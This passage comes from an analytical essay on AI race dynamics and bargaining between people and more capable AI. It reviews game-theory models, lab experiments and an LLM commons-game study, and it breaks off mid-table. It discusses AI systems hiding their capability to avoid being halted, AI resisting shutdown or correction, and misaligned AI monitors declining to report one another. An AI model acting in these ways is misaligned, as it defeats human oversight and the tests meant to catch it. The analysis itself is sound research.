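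A party that is falling behind can also try to catch up, even if that means taking risks that threaten everyone. In *The IAEA Solution*, a draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask whether the leader in such a race could persuade its rival to drop out. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons.

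In their model, two states build up knowledge about AI. In each period a state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both states. Each new discovery by the leading state has some chance of being the breakthrough to "transformative AI", and nobody knows in advance which one it will be. After the breakthrough, neither state has any further moves, and in every later period the state that made it benefits and the other loses.

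Under the proposed pact, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader discovers something, it gives the laggard one older piece of knowledge, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes its research, both go back to racing. The leader gains because it is certain to reach the breakthrough first. The laggard receives a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

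Paying the laggard in cash often fails, for a reason that resembles Fearon's commitment problem. The leader would keep making discoveries while the laggard stood still, until the laggard was too far behind to race and the leader could stop paying. Foreseeing this, the laggard would start racing before that point. The leader can foresee that too and would stop paying even earlier, so the deal unravels back to the start. A single large payment is no better, because the laggard could take the money and keep racing. Sharing technology avoids the problem by keeping the laggard close enough that its threat to resume racing stays believable. Cash can still work when discoveries are rare, and in some cases it works when sharing doesn't. Sharing works better when discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is probably far off.

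When winning the race matters a great deal, the pact may work only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, the outcome depends on how many discoveries the laggard is behind:

- **One discovery:** the laggard refuses the pact, because it has a good chance of winning.
- **Two discoveries:** both states keep the pact.
- **Three or more:** the leader refuses to share, because the laggard is unlikely to catch up.

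Lower stakes can make agreement harder. If losing the race reduces a party's payoff by 1 per period instead of 4 in the same example, no pact is possible at any gap. The laggard would give up the race whatever the gap, but the leader has too little to lose by racing and won't share anything. Higher stakes make the leader willing to share at larger gaps, where the laggard is also willing to stop.

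This "Goldilocks" pattern also depends on how useful ordinary AI advances are. If they bring small benefits, a distant laggard drops out even without a pact. If they bring very large benefits, the two states race however large the gap between them. If the benefits are moderate, a leader may keep sharing with a laggard that has no real hope of winning, but only if accidents would do enough harm that the leader wants to stop the laggard from experimenting.

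Stafford and Trager also relax the assumption that each side can see what the other is doing. If the laggard can do research in secret, the pact still holds in some cases, such as when the breakthrough is far off or accidents are likely or severe. If the leader can hide its discoveries, it can instead share one piece of knowledge on a fixed schedule. That version may collapse even when nobody cheats, because after a run of bad luck the leader may have nothing left to share, and the laggard cannot tell this from cheating.

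Their real-world example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. They acknowledge that its record is hard to assess, since some studies found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons.

A more basic limit of the pact as a model of lasting cooperation is that the leader never shares the final breakthrough and the laggard accepts in advance that it will lose. The pact can therefore prevent a dangerous race while the gap is stable, but it does not restrain the leader once the gap becomes decisive.

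### How a lead affects safety

In Stafford and Trager's model, states choose whether to do research but not how carefully to do it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models the choice of how careful to be, and shows that developers may sacrifice safety to finish first. Each developer makes this choice once, and whoever finishes even slightly ahead wins everything.

In a simple race of this kind, a developer with a lead can give up some speed for safety and still win. Suppose each developer chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Its speed is its skill minus its safety level. The faster developer wins, and the more skilled one wins ties. A developer gets 1 if it wins safely and 0.5 if its rival does, and both get 0 if there is a disaster.

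If the leader is 0.3 ahead in skill, it can choose a safety level of 0.6. To beat it, the follower would have to cut its own safety below 0.3, which would make racing worth less than 0.3. The follower values a safe victory by the leader at 0.5, so letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, and the follower has no reason to cut its safety that far. With a lead of 0.1, the leader could choose a safety level of only 0.2, and with a lead of 0.5 it could be completely safe. Hostility reduces the level of safety that a given lead allows. If the follower got nothing from the leader's safe victory, a lead of 0.3 would allow a safety level of only 0.3.

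The leader can be safer in this example because the race happens once and the size of the lead is fixed, so it can give up some speed and still be sure of winning. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) allows for uncertainty by making the leader's chance of winning depend on its lead divided by technological uncertainty. When both sides pause and the lead equals the uncertainty, the leader wins 73% of the time. If uncertainty is five times as large, it wins only 55% of the time, so the same lead leaves much less room for caution.

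In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), splitting a fixed amount of resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Some models, such as the one in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), cannot show the effect of a lead because they assume equal rivals.

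A lead is less helpful if the leader loses it by slowing down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change how fast they develop their technology at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm developing at full speed. When the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

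The outcome depends mainly on how dangerous racing is. With one set of parameter values, two firms that start level with each other and with safety research cannot sustain a permanent slowdown if the disaster rate is below 0.5 per unit of time. Between 0.5 and 1, either racing or restraint can be an equilibrium. Above 1, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium.

If one firm starts ahead, restraint means letting its rival catch up, after which both slow to the pace of safety research. Whether the leader does this depends on what it expects the rival to do after catching up. In an example with a disaster rate equivalent to 0.9, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it keeps racing, so it races on unless it expects the rival to slow down too. A leader whose technology is already far ahead of safety research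 may race forever, because a pause would be long and would leave it exposed to disaster throughout.

Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. AI companies develop models internally before releasing them, so a rival may discover a breach only after a delay, and a firm that races in secret until then gains a lead it can keep. With a constant disaster rate of 0.9 and the other numbers unchanged, restraint lasts only if the delay is shorter than about 0.61 units of time. One unit is the time a firm at full speed takes to raise its capability by 1. When the disaster rate is above 1, restraint can last however long the delay is, because racing is too dangerous even for a firm that goes undetected. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

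Some researchers treat openness as helpful, while in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model it increases the danger. Stafford and Trager explain why such results differ. In a one-time race with a known finish line, each developer can use information about the other to see exactly how much it must do to win. In a continuing relationship, each side can use that information to detect and punish cheating. Stafford and Trager think the continuing relationship is closer to reality for now, because nobody knows exactly what transformative AI would require.

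*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines a pause agreed between a leading country and a following one. Its main finding is that the size of the gap matters less than how quickly the follower could close it. In an illustrative example, a follower six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. This source of progress runs out as the gap closes, so the follower would need 12 months to catch up with a paused leader. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

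The agreement can end even if neither country cheats and the gap between them stays the same. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so after two years a follower that cheated could catch up in 5.7 months instead of 12. In the example, the two countries can sustain the pause for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement impossible from the start. These durations depend on assumed payoffs and growth rates. Gan calculates how quickly a cheating follower could catch up, but assumes that a cheating leader would leave its rival 12 months to respond. His model is therefore a better guide to the follower's temptation to cheat than to the leader's.

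It also shows that, when there is no agreement, a domestic limit on monthly risk reduces the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the total risk. The limit slows the leader late in the process, when the follower can catch up at a high and dangerous level of capability.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played two-player races in which they repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, riskier kind. Participants who were behind tended to choose the risky option more often than those who were ahead. This is weak support for the idea that a lead encourages caution, because the researchers had not planned this analysis and ran it after finding no support for their original hypotheses. When both players had just chosen the safe option, the effect of being ahead was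 statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). Among participants who had just taken a risk themselves, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction.

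## Models of bargaining between people and more capable AI systems

In the race models, the weaker party is a developer or a state that might still catch up. People dealing with a far more capable AI system may never catch up, so their agreements with it need some other support. Several writers expect that support to come either from people and AI continuing to need each other or from the same law binding both. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models mutual need and finds that it stops protecting people even before AI can do entirely without them.

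### Why cooperation might last

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith (2024) argues that most people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better than them at every task. The argument rests on comparative advantage, the principle that each party should do the work that requires it to give up the least valuable alternatives. Suppose a certain amount of computing power could do $1,000 worth of a doctor's work in an hour, while a human doctor could do $200 worth. If the same computing power could do $2,000 worth of engineering in that hour, using it to see patients would waste $1,000, so it makes sense to leave the patients to the human doctor. The argument holds only if computing power stays scarce and people don't need the same scarce resources as AI.

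In *Prefer law to values*, the economist Robin Hanson (2009) compares living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they care mainly about whether the locals respect their property. Hanson likewise does not assume that people will stay useful. He argues that if robots kept the peace with people under the same law they used among themselves, people could live comfortably on "retirement income" from what they own, whatever the robots valued.

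Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose changing the law first. An AI system is currently its developer's property, and the developer has good reason to switch off or reprogram a system whose goals differ from its own. A capable system would have good reason to resist. This puts the two sides in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best by disabling the other first. A promise never to switch the system off would not help, because in this model people are the side that cannot credibly commit to keeping a promise.

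Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. People and AI systems could then make many small trades that courts can enforce, and either side would lose the income from future trades if it attacked. In one of their examples, a party that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 10 and the opponent gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 2. Three rounds of honest trade bring each party 12, so peace is the better choice for a party that expects peace, but a party that expects an attack should still attack. Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early, before AI systems are dangerous, because people would then be giving up control they could have kept, which is a believable sign that people mean to cooperate.

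The example works only if a party that attacks in the last round ends up with no more than 12 in total, including its earlier earnings from trade. An AI that had grown strong through trade might end up with more. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal cannot restrain a system that could defeat people with trivial losses and had nothing to gain from them. To keep AI systems from reaching that point, they would attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on self-improvement without human oversight. They also want people to keep some way to impose large losses on an AI that attacks, such as a mechanism that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips.

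They cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between human groups. For example, Hindus and Muslims have less conflict today in Indian cities where they traded in the past. But neither community was about to become useless to the other, whereas people risk becoming useless to AI.

### Peace on poor terms

As in Fearon's model, people and AI could both gain by avoiding a war, but the terms of the peace would depend on how each would fare in one. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and the winner would get the rest. If each side has an even chance of winning, each can expect 40% from fighting. If the AI's chance rises to 90%, it can expect 72% and people only 8%, so people might accept a peace that leaves them with as little as 8%.

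A peaceful agreement can leave people much worse off than they were before AI existed. Mohseni therefore distinguishes the pre-AI baseline, which is what people had before AI, from their disagreement point, which is what they would have if bargaining failed. The disagreement point can be lower because it includes any harm the AI would then do to them. The AI could do this harm without violence, such as by outbidding people for land and energy. For example, a farmer whose new neighbour can divert the river may gladly sign a deal that avoids a feud and still harvest less than before the neighbour arrived.

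Bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement point, which is what it would get if the two reached no agreement. People who hope for lasting cooperation usually want more than that. Mohseni describes this hope with the biological term mutualism, a relationship that leaves each party better off than it would be without the other.

### What people can charge for their help

The model treats all people as one party and all AI systems as another, and it requires only that AI systems act as if they pursue goals. The two parties divide one unit of resources. A share of x is worth 1 − e^(−sx) to people, where s is the productivity of the resources people hold. Before AI, people held the whole unit and s was 1, so their position was worth about 0.63. If AI raises s to 4, a share of 0.25 is worth the same to them.

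The AI uses the rest of the resources to pursue its own goal. Its capability is how much it produces from one unit of resources when people cooperate. Its independence is the fraction of that capability it would keep without their cooperation, from 0 if it can do nothing alone to 1 if people add nothing. Suppose for now that the AI cares only about its goal and that people cannot harm it. The table shows what an AI with a capability of 100 gains by cooperating.

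| Independence | AI's output without people | AI's output if people cooperate and get 0.25 | Largest share the AI would give people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20 | 75 | 0.80 |
| 0.60 | 60 | 75 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 75 | 75 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 90 | 75 | 0.10 |

Exchange alone can keep people above their earlier position only while independence is below 0.75. The limit is lower if people need more than 0.25 to keep working and maintaining the infrastructure that the AI uses. Competition between AI systems for human partners can raise people's share to at most the figure in the last column.

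Capability does not affect the limit. With a capability of 10, every output in the table would be a tenth as large, and the AI would make the same choices. So a widening capability gap between people and AI matters here only if it brings other changes, such as greater independence.

People have a second source of leverage if they can harm the AI. Suppose independence is 0.9 and people could destroy 20 units of output if bargaining failed. The AI would get 70 units from a conflict, so it would give up a share of up to 0.30 to avoid one. People could keep their share of 0.25, but through deterrence rather than mutualism, because the AI would do better if they did not exist. Deterrence weakens if the AI's capability grows and the threat does not. At a capability of 1,000, 20 units are only 2% of what the AI could produce, and it would give up at most 0.12.

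Even when a good deal is possible, people may not get it. The model's measure of bargaining power covers advantages such as patience and speed. Suppose the AI depends completely on people, and people would lose half the value of their pre-AI position if bargaining failed. With equal bargaining power, people get a share of about 0.40, well above the 0.25 they need. As the AI's bargaining power approaches its maximum, their share falls to about 0.095, which is worth no more to them than their disagreement point. The AI never gives people less than it takes to keep them working, but that may be very little.

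Mohseni considers an illustrative path where independence and bargaining power rise together. He finds that exchange stops protecting people when independence reaches about 0.34, even though a deal that benefited both sides would have remained possible until independence reached 0.67.

### How much the AI would have to care

When independence reaches 1 and people can no longer harm the AI, every resource they hold reduces the AI's output without benefiting it. People can then keep their earlier position only if the AI cares how they fare. In the model, alignment is the weight, from 0 to 1, that the AI puts on people's payoff, with the remaining weight on its own goal.

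At a capability of 10, leaving people a share of 0.25 costs the AI 2.5 units of output and gives people a payoff of 0.63. If alignment is α, the AI is willing to do this only if

α × 0.63 ≥ (1 − α) × 2.5,

which requires α to be at least about 0.80. At a capability of 100, the same share costs 25 units and α must be at least about 0.98. These are minimums that apply however the two sides bargain. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, the requirements rise to 0.87 and 0.99.

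The exact figures depend on the units chosen for the two payoffs, so nobody could measure a real system and compare it with 0.98. The upward trend holds whatever the units, but it depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals, the assumption that as AI grows more capable, an extra unit of resources becomes worth more and more to it relative to its worth to people. An AI with a goal it could largely satisfy would not need near-perfect alignment.

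### Bargaining while the AI is still growing

In a two-period version of the model, people make a first deal with an AI that still depends on them. They can then halt AI development and keep that deal, or let development continue and bargain again with a stronger AI. Continuing could benefit both sides, but people will halt if they expect worse terms later. The reasoning is the same as in Fearon's account of rising states, with a halt in place of a war. If the AI could commit to a particular later share, people would halt only when no later share could leave both sides better off.

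A moderately aligned AI can make the problem worse. In Mohseni's numerical example, capability rises from 2 to 100 between the two periods. With no alignment, people halt wastefully in 65% of the combinations of later independence and bargaining power. At an alignment of 0.8, they halt wastefully in 86%, because the AI gives them such a generous first deal that they have more to lose by continuing. The share is still 43% at an alignment of 0.99 and reaches zero only by 0.998.

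Any mechanism that commits the AI to later terms must restrain it even though it may eventually outwit whoever enforces them. People and the AI must also bargain over what the mechanism will guarantee. People can therefore expect better terms, and a better chance of enforcing those terms, if they build the mechanism while the AI still needs them.

People also need to know when to halt an AI. If they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI has a reason to look weaker than it is, whether or not it cares about people. Mohseni proves that if highly capable systems are rare enough, and hiding takes little effort and is hard to detect, all of them will hide their capability. Tests would then fail in the cases where people need them, and finding that a system had hidden its capability would not show that it was misaligned. This is a problem for if-then commitments, which require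 a safeguard or a stop once a model reaches a stated capability.

### Which AI systems spread and which people keep leverage

Real AI systems come in many versions, which developers copy, modify and retire. Mohseni assumes that versions spread in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned version that leaves people 0.25 of the resources keeps 0.75, while a misaligned version that leaves them nothing keeps everything except what it loses to sanctions, such as monitors taking its resources, developers retiring it or customers abandoning it.

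If monitors catch 40% of misaligned systems and take half of each one's resources, misaligned systems keep 80% of their resources on average and spread. If monitors catch 60%, misaligned systems keep 70% and die out. Misaligned systems die out only if their expected loss exceeds the share that aligned systems leave to people.

AI monitors add a danger because misaligned ones do not report misaligned systems. Suppose monitors would catch 60% of misaligned systems if all the monitors were aligned. Misaligned systems then die out if they start below a sixth of the population and take over if they start above it. One well-aligned system also cannot make up for the others. If several systems share the job of supporting people, any system that cares too little about people keeps its resources and grows, until people's share falls to 0.25 or below.

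People are not really a single party. If several identical groups can each supply what the AI needs, they will undercut one another until the winner gets only its disagreement point, which is what it would have with no deal, however badly the AI needs the input. Leverage therefore belongs to whoever controls something the AI needs and cannot get elsewhere.

In one of Mohseni's computed examples, 5% of the population controls the chips or other inputs on which the AI depends. This group stays above its pre-AI baseline with no alignment until the AI's independence passes 0.92. The rest of the population needs an alignment of 0.81 to do the same when independence is only 0.5. The difference comes from assuming that the rest have less bargaining power and more to lose from a conflict. With the small group's advantages, they would need no alignment at an independence of 0.5. Even so, the example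 is a reason to worry that proposals to keep AI in check by controlling computing power may preserve human leverage without giving most people any of it.

### Proofs and assumptions

Mohseni proves the limits on exchange, the minimum levels of alignment and the conditions under which misaligned versions spread. Any prediction that real AI will cross those limits depends on assumptions about how it develops. The model does not show that more capable AI will become more independent, gain bargaining power or be able to do more harm to people, or that people's threats and sanctions will weaken. If new tasks that require people keep appearing, AI may never become independent enough for exchange to fail.

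The premise of insatiable goals strongly affects how much alignment the model requires. Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of the other assumptions, first with goals that become more valuable to pursue as capability grows and then with goals that do not. About 42% of the combinations required an alignment of 0.9 or more with the first kind of goal, and none did with the second. Exchange alone was enough in 37% of combinations with either kind. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose to examine and are not probabilities, but they show that the model requires near-perfect alignment only when goals are insatiable.

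The result about which versions spread assumes that versions that keep more resources are copied more. Today, developers decide which systems to copy, and they could favour systems that leave more to people, which counts as a sanction in the model. This sanction works only while developers can tell which systems are misaligned, so it would weaken if more capable systems were better at hiding misalignment.

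### Objections and replies

People may always add something, as comparative advantage seems to imply, but still not add enough to meet their needs. At an independence of 0.9, people add a tenth of the AI's output, but in the running example they need a quarter of all resources. *On comparative advantage and AGI* similarly argues that comparative advantage does not ensure enough work for everyone or pay above any given level. *Why I'm worried about job loss* adds that people could keep a comparative advantage in a handful of tasks at a fraction of their current wages.

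Smith's original argument included an exception. If AI developers could turn more energy directly into more computing power, they might profit by outbidding people for energy, even if people starved. In the preface to a 2026 repost of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith puts this exception first and supports laws to limit how much land and energy data centres use. Salib and Goldstein accept the exception, but suggest that a very capable AI might end the energy shortage by developing fusion power. Its scarce input would then be chips, which people do not need to survive. Comparative advantage therefore protects people best when AI's scarcest input is something they can live without, or when a government reserves enough of the shared inputs for them.

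Growth might also greatly reduce the share of resources needed to support people. If AI made human resources 40 times as productive by the time its own capability reached 100, people would need a share of only 0.025. The minimum alignment would then stay at 0.80 instead of rising to 0.98. Mohseni accepts this but replies that an AI that doesn't care about people would have no reason to give them even a small share. People also need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce those needs only so far. The possibility of such growth is a strong objection to the claim that alignment must be nearly perfect, but not to the claim that some alignment is necessary.

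In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) argues for giving AIs legal rights, for reasons similar to Salib and Goldstein's. An AI of roughly human ability that wanted only to make paperclips would do better by buying and manufacturing them than by stealing them, because theft might get it switched off. A commenter replied that as AI grew stronger, it would lose less by going to war and people would have less to offer it, so in the end it might offer them nothing more than a painless death.

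Barnett also argues, according to Mohseni, that an AI that no longer needs people has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that if the AI could get everything it wanted without touching what people have, mutualism would have ended but people would be no worse off than before AI. They would lose only if the AI wanted the same land, energy or materials, as an AI with insatiable goals would.

Even an AI with modest goals may be unwilling to let people correct it. If people value both their material comfort and their ability to correct the AI, some alignment is necessary at every level of capability. With better oversight, more alignment is necessary, because an AI that people can reliably correct gives up more by accepting correction.

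Legal institutions might protect people after they stop being useful, as Hanson hopes. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* begins with the idea that a stronger party would seem to gain by taking people's property if it was worth more than the cost of taking it plus whatever people might have produced with it. Law can raise that cost, especially if AI systems rely on the same law to protect their property from one another. For law to deter a fully independent AI in the running example, however, breaking it would have to cost the AI more than a quarter of everything it could produce. Hanson's argument is therefore strongest if AI systems cannot take people's property without making their own much less secure, and it fails if they can easily make an exception for people.

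Mohseni adds that somebody has to enforce the law. If another AI enforces it, people depend on how much that AI cares about them. If the restraint is built into the AI itself, it is a form of alignment. If AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, the stronger party is whoever controls it, and everyone else depends on how much those people care about them.

Some biological partnerships between very unequal parties have lasted. Mitochondria, which supply most complex cells with energy, descend from bacteria that once lived independently, and they have persisted inside their hosts even though most of their genes have moved to the host's nucleus. But when a single-celled organism called *Monocercomonoides* acquired another way to do an essential job that its mitochondrion had done, it lost the mitochondrion. Similarly, the United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and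 motor vehicles replaced them. Domesticated species can also survive because people control their breeding and care. Under a similar arrangement with AI, many people might survive, but the AI would decide how many there were and how they lived.

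## Experiments that give people or AI agents unequal power

The models in the last three sections describe what parties would do if they consistently pursued given aims. Laboratory experiments test how people, and more recently language models, behave when some of them have more power than others. Researchers usually assign power at random, so a strong player's behaviour reflects the position rather than the kind of person who tends to reach it.

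The controlled setting limits what these experiments can show. The players are mostly young adults in university laboratories or people recruited online, who play with anonymous strangers for about an hour and earn a few dollars or a few tens of dollars. Nobody has worked for a strong position or will still hold it the next day. Most of the games contain no promises, so researchers have to use cooperation as a proxy for keeping an agreement. Power also tends to stay fixed throughout the game. The results are therefore better evidence about which kinds of inequality damage cooperation than about what happens while a gap is growing.

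### Power that shifts during the game

Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, tested Fearon's model of a declining state with 72 students. In each pair, player A proposed how to split a prize of $1. Player B could accept and bargain again in the next period, or choose a lottery that cost each player 20 cents and gave the winner the whole prize from then on. A's chance of winning the lottery rose from 30% in the first period to 70% in every later one, so B had a reason to fight early.

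Every pair faced the same shift in power. Tingley varied only the chance that the game would continue after each period, which was 30% for half the students and 70% for the rest. In theory, B should accept a first offer of 73 cents when the chance is 30%, but refuse even the whole dollar when it is 70%.

After some practice, the students moved in the predicted direction. In the second half of each session, players in the B position refused 61% of first offers of 70 cents or more when the game was likely to continue, and 35% when it was not. Across offers of every size, the difference was smaller (63% against 51%) and statistically weaker (p = 0.08), and it did not appear in the first half of the sessions. Behaviour also fell well short of the theory's all-or-nothing prediction. B players accepted nearly four in ten of the generous offers they should have refused, and refused a third of those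 that were good enough or very nearly so.

McBride and Skaperdas (2009), in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, ran an experiment based on a different model, in which open conflict changes the two sides' later positions. Their participants also chose risky conflict more often as the future became more important. Both experiments support the claim that a long future can make a commitment problem worse. In the results reported here, neither experiment varied the size of the shift in power, so they don't show whether a wider gap causes more fighting than a narrow one.

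### Some people can manage alone

*Self-reliance crowds out group cooperation and increases wealth inequality* (Gross, Veistola and colleagues, 2020) reports the experiment closest to Firm A's decision to build its own laboratory. Fifty groups of four people faced a repeated threat, like villagers preparing for a flood. In each round, everyone received some units and lost whatever they had kept unless they were protected. The group could protect all its members for 180 units, or a member could buy private protection. The experiment varied this outside option, which was unavailable in some rounds and cost 75, 65, 55 or 45 units in others.

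When nobody could buy private protection, 78% of groups bought shared protection. Fewer groups cooperated as private protection became cheaper. When it cost 45, none of the groups whose members had equal resources cooperated, and 93% of their members bought private protection.

The groups in that last result lost nothing by splitting up, because going alone cost 45 units, the same as an equal share of the collective protection. Firm A was in the same position when it could earn 3 a year without Firm B. The decline at higher prices is more worrying, because four people paying 75 units each spend 300 on protection they could have bought together for 180.

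In half the groups, two members received 120 units a round and the other two received only 60. When private protection was cheapest, these groups cooperated more than the others did, and 26% of them still bought shared protection. Some of the richer members paid towards it although they did not need it. Those who had given more to a stranger in a separate test also contributed more to shared protection, so the poorer members' safety depended partly on whom the researchers had grouped them with.

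At prices of 75 and 65, only the richer members could afford private protection, and they also used this as leverage. When the poorer members contributed little, the richer ones tended to withdraw, and the poorer ones then paid more. This resembles Firm B's payments to keep Firm A in the testing agreement, except that some groups failed to reach new terms. The poorer members were the most likely to end a round with nothing, and the gap in earnings grew as private protection became cheaper.

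Gross and colleagues also let the groups vote on whether an outsider should decide for them. In the unequal groups, 51% of the poorer members wanted this, compared with 37% of the richer ones, and a vote succeeded only 30% of the time. The outsiders' decisions would have narrowed the gap in earnings considerably. The richer members, who had less need of a common authority, were less willing to accept one. This fits the problem that a wide gap in power creates for Hobbes's argument.

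### Some people can punish harder

Unequal power to punish seems to harm cooperation less. In *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma*, Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace (2010) had people in groups of four contribute to a shared fund, then let them pay to reduce any other member's earnings. Some groups gave all four members equal power to punish, while in others one member's punishments reduced earnings by more than anyone else's.

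Nikiforakis and colleagues found that groups whose members had unequal power to punish cooperated about as well as equal groups with the same average power. The strong members contributed about as much as the weak ones, though they punished more and earned more. The researchers had seen reasons to expect that inequality could either help or hurt cooperation. A strong member can discipline free riders without waiting for help, but also has less to fear from the others, and the group depends on whether that member chooses to punish.

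Players in that experiment did not know who had punished them, so they could not retaliate. Bone, Wallace and colleagues made retaliation possible in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (2015). They had 120 people play a prisoner's dilemma in pairs for 50 rounds and paid them £16.69 on average. After each round, a player could spend one unit to punish the other, who lost one unit if the punisher was weak and four if the punisher was strong. Either player could also sit out a round. Everyone played one game against someone of equal strength and one against someone of unequal strength.

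Both weak and strong players cooperated more with strong partners. Weak players cooperated in 77% of rounds with a strong partner and 70% with a weak one. Strong players cooperated in 84% of rounds with a strong partner and still did so in 78% with a weak one. These rates exclude rounds in which a player sat out. Weak players sat out 19% of rounds with strong partners and 12% with weak ones, so their higher cooperation rate with strong partners overstates how well the two got on.

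Actual punishment did not make players more cooperative. Among weak players who had just cheated a cooperating partner, 35% cooperated in the next round if they were punished and 43% if they were not, a difference too small to count as an effect. The partner's own behaviour did matter. Players who had cheated switched to cooperation 48% of the time if their partner had cooperated, but 10% of the time if their partner had also cheated. Players sometimes took revenge on strong punishers but never on weak ones, the opposite of what Bone and colleagues had expected.

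In both experiments the strong player still needed the others. In any round that Bone's players completed, the strong player could profit only if the weak one cooperated. The results suggest that agreements can survive when one side becomes much better at hurting the other, as long as it remains equally dependent. The experiment by Gross and colleagues, which changed how dependent the players were, gives less reason for optimism.

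### Inequality that helps

Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019), in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, separated a party's resources from its productivity, although the two often grow together. They recruited 436 people online, and 203 pairs finished the game. In each of at least 20 rounds, both players received tokens and decided how many to put into a shared pot. The researchers multiplied each contribution by that player's productivity and divided the total equally. Participants received $1 plus an average bonus of $1.70.

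A player who withholds tokens saves some of their value, because only half of what they produce comes back to them. The player also risks losing the partner's future contributions. Let e be a player's tokens per round, r the player's productivity and δ the chance of another round. Full cooperation between players 1 and 2 can last only if

δ × r₂e₂/2 ≥ (1 − r₁/2) × e₁,

and if the same holds with the two players reversed. The table applies this condition to the five versions of the game.

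| Tokens (player 1, player 2) | Productivity (player 1, player 2) | Lowest δ at which full cooperation can last |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 50 | 1.6, 1.6 | 0.25 |
| 75, 25 | 1.6, 1.6 | 0.75 |
| 50, 50 | 1.9, 1.3 | 0.37 |
| 75, 25 | 1.9, 1.3 | 0.23 |
| 25, 75 | 1.9, 1.3 | None |

When the less productive player holds most of the tokens, that player saves 26.25 per round by contributing nothing and can lose at most 23.75 per round if the partner stops contributing, so cooperation isn't worthwhile for that player, however patient they are. When the more productive player holds most of the tokens, full cooperation is slightly easier to sustain than between two equals.

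The participants behaved largely as this suggests. Of the five versions, the one in which the more productive player was also richer produced the largest gains. Most rich players in these pairs contributed the same proportion of their tokens as their partner did, so if the poorer player contributed all 25, the richer one contributed all 75. When the less productive player was richer, contributions were much lower, and the rich player often matched only the number of tokens their partner gave.

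A leading AI developer may well have both more computing power and better researchers than its rivals, which would put it in the favourable case. But inequality helps only up to a limit. With these productivities, full cooperation fails at any δ once the more productive player holds more than about 93% of the tokens, because the other player's contributions are then too small to be worth cooperating for. Hauser and colleagues prove that every game of this type has such a limit.

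Their favourable case is also unusual among experiments on inequality. *The negative effects of inequality on Social Capital*, a 2023 review of many experiments, finds compelling evidence that inequality reduces trust, discourages cooperation and encourages unethical behaviour. Its findings on generosity are less clear.

Being able to choose partners does not necessarily protect the weak either. In *Inequality and cooperation in social networks*, an online experiment with 1,080 people, participants sought out wealthier partners and cooperated with them at greater cost to themselves to keep them. This increased inequality across the network. In Foley and colleagues' simulations, the strong agents that others avoided were bullies. But a wealthy partner is worth keeping if it treats people reasonably well, and perhaps for some time after it stops treating them well.

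### Language models as bosses and kings

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tested how eleven language models manage a shared resource when one agent is in a stronger position than the rest. In each game, four copies of the same model shared a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. After each round, the money left in the pool doubled, up to $120, so the agents could together take $60 from a full pool without shrinking it. If less than $12 remained, the pool was permanently lost. Each round, an agent's payoff was a third of what it took plus a quarter of what everyone left.

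There were four versions of the game:

- **Equal agents:** all four chose at the same time and could take up to $30 each.
- **Boss:** one agent chose last, after seeing what the others had taken, but had the same $30 limit.
- **King:** the last agent could take everything that remained.
- **King who can lie:** the king also announced the size of the pool before the others chose, and only the king knew the true figure.

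Borah ran each version five times with each model. The table shows how many of the five runs lasted all 12 rounds.

| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
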